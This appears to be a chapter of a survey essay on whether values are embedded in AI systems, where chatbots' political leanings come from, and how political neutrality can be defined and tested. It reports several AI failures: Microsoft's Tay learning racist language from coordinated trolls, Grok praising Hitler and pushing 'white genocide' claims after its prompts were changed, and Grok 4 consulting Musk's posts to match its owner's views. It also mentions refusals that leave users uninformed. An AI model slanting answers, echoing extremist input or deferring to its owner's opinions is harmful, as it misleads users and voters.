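If values can enter through old files, coloured labels and cut-offs, it may be a mistake to look for them in the code, as Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio think. Like Pitt, they place values in people, and they don't see how a string of ones and zeros could contain one. "AI" can refer to the code and the machines that run it, or to the whole arrangement of people, institutions and code that produces a result. They think we can make sense of the values involved only by considering the whole arrangement, and even then people attribute values to it based on what it does.

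Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering on a social network. The advertisement was explicitly gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. An auction decided which advertisement each user saw, and companies selling products bid more for the attention of young women, which made women more expensive to reach. The bias came from the auction rules combined with the advertisers' budgets and their ideas about who buys things, not from any instruction in the code to favour men.

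Johnson and Verdicchio challenge van de Poel with the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Its designers intended it to protect Israeli lives. Suppose that it does, but Hamas then finds a tactic that gets missiles through. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has left the system, even though nobody has changed the code, and whether Hamas removed it. They think such questions show that "embedding" is the wrong way to describe a system's relation to values.

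Van de Poel reasonably answers that a dike still embodies safety after a freak storm floods the town, because embodying a value depends on what happens under appropriate circumstances. If such storms become common, the dike no longer provides safety under normal conditions and needs rebuilding. His account also includes people and institutions, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about whether designers can put a value into a component or people only ever attribute one to the arrangement.

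If an object has only the values people attribute to it, there must be some way to tell a good attribution from a bad one. People attribute conflicting values to Iron Dome, which some see as protection and others as a tool of domination. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that people have reasons for their attributions, including an object's properties and effects. Those reasons are enough to distinguish the complaint that women missed job advertisements, which anyone can check by counting, from mere dislike of the company.

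Their main practical point is that rewriting code may not solve the problem. The advertising case supports this, since companies would still pay more to reach young women. But changing code can be a good way to fix a problem that began elsewhere. The network could change its auction so that job advertisements reached men and women equally, which would be much easier than changing how every advertiser values its customers.

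### Effects that nobody intended

Winner's harvester and the job advertisements both raise the question of whether an effect counts as an embedded value if nobody intended it. Friedman and Nissenbaum would count such an effect as bias if it was systematic and unfair. Van de Poel wouldn't count it as an embodied value. He gives the example of a recommender system (software that picks what users see next) that its designers built to serve customers but that regularly traps them in echo chambers. He prefers to say that the system fails to embody values such as truth and respect, rather than that it embodies their opposites. He argues that if embodied values didn't have to be intended, the bread knife would embody killing, and every object would embody far too many values.

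I don't find this convincing, because his other condition already excludes the knife. It requires a value to follow from proper use, and murder isn't the proper use of a bread knife. But the recommender creates echo chambers when customers use it as its designers planned. The wider sense of "embedded" is more useful for citizens. If a chatbot regularly favours one party in ordinary use, voters need to know that, whether or not anyone intended it.

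Intention matters more for blame, since a developer that deliberately slants a chatbot deserves more blame than one whose chatbot acquires the same slant by accident. But van de Poel himself thinks that once harm occurs systematically, a lack of intent no longer excuses designers, and they have a duty to redesign the system to prevent it.

The blame for an AI system's behavior can be shared, as it was with Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Trolls coordinated to teach it racist and antisemitic language, and they deserve blame for that. Microsoft didn't want this result and shut Tay down in less than a day. But the company should have foreseen something like this, because it had released a program that learned from strangers on a site known for abuse. Marty Wolf and colleagues argue that developers of software that learns from the public have a greater responsibility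 than other developers to consider what it might learn.

Slower effects are harder to judge. People noticed Tay's offensive tweets without an audit, but a small slant in answers about housing policy could last for years without any user seeing enough answers to detect it. Developers, unlike users, can run thousands of test questions, so a developer that never checks for a slant can't plead ignorance.

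## Whether a model's political leanings come from its makers or its training data

A developer that wants to correct a model's political slant needs to know where it came from. One explanation is that the developer introduced it through the examples, ratings and principles used in post-training and through the system prompt. The other is that it came from the training text, so the developer mostly passes on what newspapers, governments and internet users wrote.

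The two explanations overlap, because developers choose the training data and post-training is also training on text. Here, "makers" means what a developer does to shape behaviour after pretraining, and "data" means text that other people wrote for their own purposes and the developer gathered in bulk. Defined this way, the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| | If the makers explain the leaning | If the data explain it |
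|---|---|---|
| Base model, before post-training | Little consistent leaning | Already leans like the finished model |
| Models from rival developers | Differ, in line with each developer's aims | Lean alike, having learned from much the same web |
| One model asked in several languages | Similar answers | Answers closer to the views common in each language |
| New post-training on the same base model | Leaning changes | Leaning mostly stays |
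| New pretraining text, same post-training | Leaning mostly stays | Leaning changes |

### Models from different countries

The best-known study in this dispute is *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), first circulated as a preprint in 2024. The researchers tested 19 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked the models to describe 3,991 people with some political relevance, from heads of state to philosophers and comedians, rather than to give opinions. All of the people were born after 1850 and had Wikipedia summaries in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, the six official languages of the United Nations. The researchers questioned each model in whichever of these languages it supported.

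The researchers asked a model to tell them about someone, such as Edward Snowden. They then opened a new conversation, showed the same model its own description, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude rated its description of Snowden as neutral. The researchers also compared the descriptions with Wikipedia to check that the model knew who the person was.

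To relate these ratings to politics, they labelled each person with the causes that person supported or opposed, using 61 labels adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos. A model's average rating of everyone with a given label showed how favourable the model was to that cause. The largest difference ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7% of the variation between combinations of model and language.

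Western models described people associated with equality, minority rights and human rights more favourably than other models did, while models from Arab countries described them less favourably. Chinese models described critics of China more negatively. Models also described China's supporters more favourably when asked in Chinese, and people sympathetic to Russia or the Soviet Union more favourably when asked in Russian. The differences were largest when both the model's country and the language changed. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders less favourably.

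Buyl and colleagues inferred "the ideology of their creators" from where each company is based and did not measure what any developer believes. A company's location also correlates with the languages in its model's training data. YandexGPT officially supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up more of its training data than of Claude's. If YandexGPT describes Russian leaders favorably, the cause could be its developer's wishes or the text it was trained on. The researchers say they did not try to identify causes and that these influences are hard to disentangle.

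Comparisons within one country are more informative because they hold the language constant. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, so the models' leanings don't consistently match what most people would assume about the companies' politics. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba was aiming at international users and Baidu at the home market. If so, the models reflect the companies' customers more than the companies' beliefs.

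Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects may be small in isolation but could matter given how many people will use the models (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026). The team collected the models' answers in late 2024, so the results describe an older generation of products.

### The same model in another language

If a developer's choices determined a model's politics, translating a question shouldn't change the answer much. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models 24 political questions, mostly about Asia, the Middle East and eastern Europe. They worded each question three ways and took the majority answer.

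The nine models' answers matched surprisingly often. All nine took the same side on 8 issues according to the paper's introduction, but on 11 according to its results. Their answers all supported Ukraine in its war with Russia, for example, and described American foreign policy as imperialist. Developers in the United States, France and China are unlikely to have each chosen that last answer, so it probably came from training text the models shared.

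The researchers then tried to change the answers in four ways: arguing for the other side, giving arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and asking in a language spoken where the dispute is. In the seven models that could handle the translated questions, changing the language altered 30 stances, an opposing argument altered 27, arguments for both sides altered 25, and reversing the question altered 15. The count for language isn't quite comparable with the others. The team translated only 18 of the 24 questions, which lowered the count, but when a dispute had two local languages they counted a change in either one, which raised it.

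The disputes with two languages are better evidence. In these disputes, the models switched sides 36.7% of the time when the language changed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

DeepSeek's model better fits the explanation that political leanings come from a model's makers. It took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, whereas most of the other models opposed the government on most of them. Two of the four methods did change its answer about human rights in Xinjiang. More Chinese text in its training could have produced this pattern, and so could DeepSeek's post-training. The company may not have had a free choice, since *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that a model inherits from its data and restrictions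 that the Chinese state requires companies to apply.

Alali and colleagues often made the models pick a side, which people using a chatbot rarely do. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) instead had 11 models from nine developers write freely on 14 topics in 16 languages. On each topic in each language, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were supposed to be neutral. The researchers then used software to place the neutral passages on a line between the model's own passages for and against, and called their average position the "neutral point".

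The wording of the researchers' individual requests accounted for 88% of the variation in where the neutral passages fell. Of the other 12%, language accounted for 62%, topic for 26% and the model for 12%. Language thus explained about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model, though both shares of the total were small. No language leaned the same way on every topic, and two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or in reverse order on another.

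The shifts were also similar across models. The average of any ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61. Nine competing developers probably didn't produce the same pattern on purpose, which suggests that it came from the text available in each language. But every model received the same translated phrases, so a bad translation would have shifted them all together. The method could also miss a developer's influence, because it compares a model's neutral writing only with that model's own arguments. If a developer had tilted all three kinds of passage equally, the neutral point would not move.

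### What the text can do by itself

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined whether government-controlled text influences models' answers. They asked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models about 37 countries, in English and in a language spoken mainly in each country. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. An American company has no obvious reason to flatter a foreign government only in that country's language.

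A correlation across countries could have other causes, so the team studied China in detail. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the wording. A developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents. Smaller languages may be more exposed to state media, which make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

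Waight and colleagues then changed the text a model learned from. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They gave each version the same standard post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects in the same direction. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

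This shows that pretraining text can give a model a political leaning without any change in post-training. It is less clear how much this happens in commercial models. The researchers added the articles at the end of pretraining, to a model trained on little other Chinese text. The same articles would probably have less effect on a model trained on a wide range of Chinese text.

The evidence that training data shapes a model's leanings is weaker for ordinary left–right politics. Ceron and colleagues examined six datasets used to train three families of open models. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining data and by 6.3 and 4.5 to one in the two post-training datasets. They also compared the documents' stance on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' answers to 239 statements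 from European voting-advice websites. The average correlation was 0.88, and most of the base models already showed a strong match.

The match between the models' leanings and their training data is weaker evidence than it sounds, as the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it a correlation and not a cause. It is based on eight issues, and the pretraining datasets were so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would match a rival's data about as well as its own. Nobody can tell from such similar datasets what a model would say if it had learned from text that leaned the other way. However, the base models leaned weakly in the same direction before post-training, which is evidence against the explanation that the leanings come from the makers.

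### What post-training adds

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. The researchers compared the base and chat versions of seven small models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after it crossed the border. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

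Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China and other countries almost equally. Afterwards it favoured China by odds of about 18 to one. Two more of the Chinese models also moved towards China, and the three Western models moved away from it. Only Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, moved against its developer's side. Six out of seven is weak evidence of a pattern, because seven coin tosses would come out at least that lopsided one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China.

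The result for Qwen held up when Bladon and Bent replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and English-sounding Bretherland lowest. Mistral, a French model, rated Bretherland highest. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China by 56% on one form of the question and 36% on the other.

This doesn't establish that Alibaba wanted a patriotic model. Bladon and Bent point out that training for some other purpose, such as helpfulness, could have shifted the model's attitudes to countries as a side effect. They also can't rule out that base models have preferences that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. "The humans" in the title may not be responsible, since post-training examples often come from other models. The replies in WildChat, for example, came from GPT-3.5.

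Their findings may be consistent with those of Ceron and colleagues. The web is full of arguments about welfare and migration, and a base model could absorb a leaning from them. It contains much less about whether Indonesia or France was right in an imaginary airspace dispute, so post-training may have had more influence on the answer.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined the internals of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training. A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers. Earlier work had run 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the post-trained version and fitted a simple formula that used those numbers to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18 of 32, the formula scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. The model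 therefore still had an internal signal for party after Meta had trained it to be a balanced assistant.

Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to both versions and scored them with this formula. The base model's scores covered a range of 1.75, and the post-trained model's only 0.40. The writing changed in a similar way. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", but it also called abortion access a right. The post-trained model described the health-care proposal and summarised arguments on both sides of the abortion debate. The two versions gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

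Tam next broke the internal numbers into 32,768 smaller components and read the tweets that activated the most partisan ones. Five matched recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were occasionally active on the 84 sentences in the base model, but stayed at zero on every sentence in the post-trained model. Finally, Tam tested whether the partisan signal still affected the writing. Changing the signal made the base model's text more partisan, while an equal change left the post-trained model's text balanced.

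Tam concludes that Meta's post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the output without removing it, so the model's neutrality is real but could be fragile. That seems right for this model, though a model can distinguish Republican arguments from Democratic ones without preferring either party. The base model wrote in whatever voice the opening words suggested rather than supporting one party throughout. It learned many partisan voices from its pretraining text, and Meta's post-training taught it to describe them without adopting them.

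The study covers one small model from 2024, and since the formula came from the post-trained version, the base model's scores can't be read directly as left or right. Bladon and Bent found that a closely related model, Llama 3 8B, became less favourable to China after post-training. Meta's post-training may have made its models more balanced about American parties but less balanced about countries, perhaps because its staff were checking for balance between the parties.

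### Grok and direct steering

The clearest public case of someone steering a chatbot's politics is xAI's Grok, which has an account on X that replies to users' posts. On 14 May 2025 the account began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Nobody had retrained the model. xAI said the change broke company policy but did not name the person who made it.

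xAI promised closer monitoring and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In the prompt it released, xAI instructed Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media, and to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality. Distrust of the mainstream media is a political position in the United States, so xAI was asking for both neutrality and what many people would call a slant.

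In early July, xAI added instructions for Grok to treat subjective views in the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and withdrew the line about political incorrectness. Four days later, it apologised and said a software update had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said these instructions, not the underlying language model, had led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts.

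If that account is accurate, both explanations apply to the July posts. xAI instructed the bot to imitate the posts around it, and X's users wrote those posts. The episode also shows how imprecise this kind of steering is, since the company presumably wanted a blunter chatbot, not one that praised Hitler.

In a third episode that month, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions about contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. No one has found a political instruction that caused this. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, looked for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them. The company changed the prompt to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. This is an unusually literal case of a system reflecting its creator, and xAI described it as a fault. In the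 same month, xAI announced a version of Grok for the US government.

Tests published in 2026 suggest that Grok's underlying models are less distinctive than its account on X. In Alali and colleagues' study, Grok-3-mini sided with the other eight models on most questions, including those about Ukraine, the Palestinians and American foreign policy. It was also the hardest model to move, changing its stance on only five of the 24 issues. In Bućan and colleagues' tests, Grok-4.3 leaned progressive by default like its rivals, though not on economics. Musk had complained publicly for years about left-wing bias in chatbots, so if owners' beliefs reliably determined a model's defaults, Grok's should have differed more from its rivals'.

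### How far each explanation goes

Training data best explains what rival models have in common and why one model's answers change between languages. Experiments also support this explanation in the case of Chinese-language state media. The makers' influence best explains an assistant's default behavior, including whether it takes sides at all, and sudden changes like Grok's. The evidence that models reflect what their developers *believe* is much weaker. Apart from Grok, the studies mostly infer intentions from a company's nationality, and a side effect of training would produce the same results.

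Researchers have run small versions of the experiments that would separate the two influences. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model different post-training, and its stances on immigration changed. Waight and colleagues did the reverse and also saw a change. But the two studies used different models, topics and measures, so their results don't show which influence matters more.

A better experiment would vary both the pretraining text and the post-training. Researchers would pretrain two models on text that differed in its politics but was otherwise as similar as possible. They would then post-train two copies of each model, rewarding one for balanced summaries and the other for direct answers, and compare the four results. The invented scores below show one possible outcome, with negative scores for left-leaning answers and positive scores for right-leaning ones.

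| | Left-leaning text | Right-leaning text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to give balanced summaries | −1 | +1 |
| Trained to give direct answers | −6 | +6 |

Here the training text determines the direction of the slant, and post-training determines how much of it a user sees. The slant can't be split into a percentage from each, because changing the text moves the score by 2 points under one kind of post-training and by 12 under the other. Tam's results make this plausible for American party politics, but Qwen's shift on China suggests that post-training can sometimes set the direction too.

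Researchers would need to test the four models in several languages, since post-training in English may not carry over fully to Turkish or Uyghur. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 would be a practical starting point because its data and training stages are public, although pretraining even a small model twice is expensive. Researchers could also test more cheaply whether developers' beliefs matter by giving two teams with opposing politics the same base model and the same written instructions, and comparing the resulting assistants. Ali and colleagues came close to this when they tuned models on different groups' ratings, but their raters only scored answers, while a developer's staff also write the examples, choose the tests and decide when the model is good enough to release.

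## Whether political neutrality can be defined and tested

To remove a slant from a model, a developer needs to know what an unslanted answer looks like. Some writers think no such answer exists, because every baseline takes a side. Others agree that complete neutrality is impossible but think a model can come closer to it. The researcher Jonathan Stray offers a definition that anyone could test with a survey.

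### Why every baseline takes a side

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are a political position too, so the political centre is not a neutral baseline. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility. No one could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because outsiders can't see its intentions or fully trace the effects of its model's answers. Language models also produce their answers partly by chance, so a model that was neutral on average could still give a slanted reply.

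These arguments rule out an answer that is neutral from every point of view, but they don't show that all answers are equally slanted. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs about one candidate and one sentence about the other would be more neutral in procedure if it gave both three paragraphs, even if nobody can describe perfect balance. Fisher and colleagues accept this, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they list eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the systems on the market.

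| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to respond | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | A fact such as the current school budget can look like an endorsement of it |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer may persuade people anyway |
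| Uniform neutrality | Everyone who asks gets the same treatment | The answer ignores what the user needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Most current systems lean the same way |

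Some of the eight techniques conflict, although calling them all "approximations" suggests that they produce similar results. A chatbot that knows a user's party can't both ignore it, as uniform neutrality requires, and adapt to it, as reflective neutrality requires. A developer's promise to approximate neutrality therefore means very little until the developer says which technique it will use. The same is true of a neutrality requirement in a government contract.

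Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used in individual answers. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. The researchers had decided in advance that questions about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for direct rather than balanced answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views on 68.8% of those questions, which counted against it. The researchers' choice is easy to defend, but it illustrates the argument that neutrality is impossible, because even people testing for neutrality must decide which matters are not up for debate.

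### Stray's definition

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) rejects defining neutrality as having no effect on people's political choices. A developer could train a model never to change how anyone intends to vote, but people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and such a model would have to hide those reasons or lie about them. Stray doesn't think accuracy is enough either, since a writer can mislead people by choosing which true facts to include. He takes his standard from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, whose test is whether the main participants in a dispute would agree that an article presents their views accurately.

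Under Stray's standard, "maximum equal approval", an AI system asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say "fairly includes their perspective", provided that the same percentage of each side approves. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, since they are asked only "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" With two sides, let A(x) and B(x) be the shares of each that approve of answer x. The neutral answer is the one with the highest approval among those for which A(x) = B(x).

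Suppose users ask a chatbot whether their city should introduce rent control. A developer drafts five answers and shows each to supporters and opponents of the policy. The figures are invented.

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 86% | 24% |
| Argues against it | 21% | 83% |
| Declines to discuss it | 9% | 9% |
| Gives each side one short paragraph | 58% | 58% |
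| Gives each side's best arguments and evidence | 74% | 67% |

Three answers get equal or nearly equal approval, but refusing is equally unsatisfactory to everyone. Read strictly, the definition selects the short paragraphs, because 58% of each camp approves of them, even though both camps think the longer answer represents them better. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. This suggests a better rule, which is to look at each answer's approval in the camp that likes it less and choose the answer where that figure is highest. That rule selects the longer answer, with 67%. Exact equality would also be hard to establish, because a survey of 400 people in each camp has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Someone would have to decide how small a difference counts as equal.

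Strict equality also lets one hostile side rule out answers that the other side finds fair. If at most 20% of opponents would approve of any answer that didn't argue their own case, the rule would prefer an answer that only 20% of supporters found fair to one that 70% did. Stray expects low approval on the most bitter disputes, because partisans tend to see bias even in careful reporting, and gives 20% on each side as a possible result for the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide.

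His definition concerns procedure and allows unequal effects. If both camps find an answer fair and most readers then come to support rent control, the chatbot has still been neutral in his sense. He also accepts that AI systems can't and shouldn't be free of values, so he disagrees less than it first appears with the argument that neutrality is impossible. His default is based on a moral commitment to treating people with equal respect even when their ideas aren't equally good.

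### Hard cases

One side of a dispute may have its facts wrong. Under Stray's definition, a chatbot can describe the case for a flat earth fairly and then explain why it fails. But many people won't call an answer fair if it says they are mistaken, so a developer trying to maximise approval would have a reason to drop the correction. Stray expects camps that care about accuracy to withhold approval from sloppy answers, but this protects the better-informed side only if the other side doesn't withhold approval from accurate answers.

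He limits the problem by applying the rule only to controversial questions. A model would tell most users that the earth is round, though he would include the best flat-earth arguments for a user who believes them, or if an important policy depended on the question. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are open before anyone can run a survey. Other definitions require the same decision. Fisher and colleagues want models to present "reasonable" views, and OpenAI's test, described below, penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". A developer can narrow the dispute by splitting a question up. How rent control affects building is largely a matter of evidence, so equal approval is needed only on how to weigh today's tenants against future ones.

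Party positions also shift. Suppose that two parties have long supported free trade and one turns against it. Under Stray's definition, the neutral answer changes even if economists have learned nothing new, because a large camp now expects the answer to include its view. That is appropriate in a description of the debate but not in a description of the evidence. Fixed tests have the opposite problem. The Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, has stayed much the same since 2001, according to Debevc and colleagues. A model that never changes will get the same score on it every year, even if the parties have moved so that the model is now between them or to one side of both.

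Stray's definition would give every recognised camp equal weight whatever its size, but he thinks a survey can handle perhaps three to five camps. Approval from members of a party with 4% support would count as much as approval from members of a party with 45% if the smaller party made the list, but would count for nothing if it narrowly missed. He recognises that attackers could exploit this by planting text that makes a fringe view look common, and says researchers still need fair methods for choosing the camps.

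A chatbot can favour someone by refusing to answer. If it won't describe the candidates for a city council, voters are left with the names they already know, which probably helps incumbents. Fisher and colleagues add that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights, and that a model which refuses requests from only one side is biased even if each refusal is polite. A test that scored only the questions a model answered would miss these effects. Stray's survey handles refusals well, because few people in any camp would say that a refusal represented them.

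### Questionnaires and unstable scores

Many early studies of political slant gave models questionnaires written for people. One is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose from four options, ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. Their answers place them on an economic scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social scale from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

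In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had pressed models to pick an option. Without that pressure, four of the 10 models they tried never picked one, and even the model that did so most often gave no valid choice on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of the replies that didn't fit the test's format, 63% gave arguments for both sides. If a model takes a side only under pressure, its choice is weak evidence of what it tells ordinary users.

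Small changes of wording also moved the scores. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of asking how it perceived each statement, its score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic scale and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. They report that such shifts were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. But it stayed on the libertarian left with every wording, so the direction of its lean was much more stable than the size.

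In September 2026, Debevc and colleagues published a more thorough study of this instability, using eight newer open models. For each model they sampled 300 versions of the test, varying the language, the instructions, the order of the options and the symbols that labelled them. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. They also submitted 372 random sets of answers to the website to work out how it calculates scores. A model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score +4.36 on the social scale and look clearly authoritarian, regardless of the statements. They removed this effect by reversing the options and labels and averaging the results.

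This correction can also mislead, because random answers average out to the exact centre. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, scored near the centre, but only half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as they would if chosen by coin flip, so its score reflected random answers rather than moderate ones. The larger models leaned more consistently. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of economic answers pointed left. Telling it to act as a centrist mostly made its answers milder. It chose the strongest options for 21% of the economic statements instead of 61%, but 64% of its answers still pointed left.

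Averaging results over many versions of one questionnaire doesn't show that another questionnaire would give the same result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) examined 66 models, partly with Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice website, and concluded that measured bias depends on the test used. Comparing a model with a party's average answers instead of with its individual politicians also changed the measured agreement by three to eight percentage points, though not the direction of the lean.

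Some models mostly avoid taking a political position. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) gave models 105 political statements, let them reply freely and used another model to classify the replies. ChatGPT 3.5 took no clear stance 92.55% of the time, and a very small Llama model 55.02%. Copies of ChatGPT 3.5 that the researchers trained to lean left or right avoided fewer than 2% of the statements. The researchers concluded that earlier studies had overstated models' partisanship by forcing the models to choose.

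That conclusion seems right for ChatGPT 3.5, but some models in Bućan and colleagues' more recent tests rarely gave the neutral answer. Avoiding an answer doesn't prove neutrality, either. When the two models did answer, their answers fell between those of their deliberately slanted copies, but a moderately slanted model's answers would too.

### Ratings by people and combined measures

Researchers can instead show a model's answers to people from both parties. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this with 24 models and 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 ratings from 10,007 Americans, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning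 on 18 of the 30 questions. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

Agreement between the parties is good evidence, because Democrats have no obvious reason to accuse a chatbot of favouring them. But the raters judged how an answer came across, and an accurate answer can come across as partisan when the facts support one party's position. Raters also can't notice that an answer omits an argument they have never heard. The study comes close to the survey Stray wants, but its raters judged which way an answer leaned rather than whether it fairly represented their view. People might see a slight lean in an answer and still feel that it treated them fairly.

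Because every method has such gaps, Rozado (2025) combined four in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He compared models' wording with 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. He had GPT-4o-mini classify the models' policy recommendations as left, centrist or right, and rate how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. He also gave each model three political questionnaires ten times. He put the four results on a common scale and averaged them.

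All 20 chat models leaned left overall. Several methods with different weaknesses gave the same result, so measurement error is less likely to explain it. The phrase count also correlated at 0.80 with existing ratings of news outlets' bias when tested on a million articles. Rozado warns, though, that Democrats' favourite phrases may be more common in everyday English. Two of his four measures also depend on the same AI judge.

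His ranking of individual models is less reliable, as he acknowledges. Four of the five models he ranked as least biased were small, with two to seven billion parameters, and Debevc and colleagues' results suggest that some small models may look moderate because they answer erratically. He ranked two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 as the most biased, yet a few months later the American raters found Google's models the most neutral. Google may have changed its models in between, or the two methods may measure different things. Someone would need to apply both methods to the same version to find out.

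### Developers that grade themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025, and both used AI models as judges. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers 100 topics. Staff wrote five questions on each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative, for a total of about 500. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

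- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side selectively
- refusing without good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. The models were less objective when answering charged liberal questions than charged conservative ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

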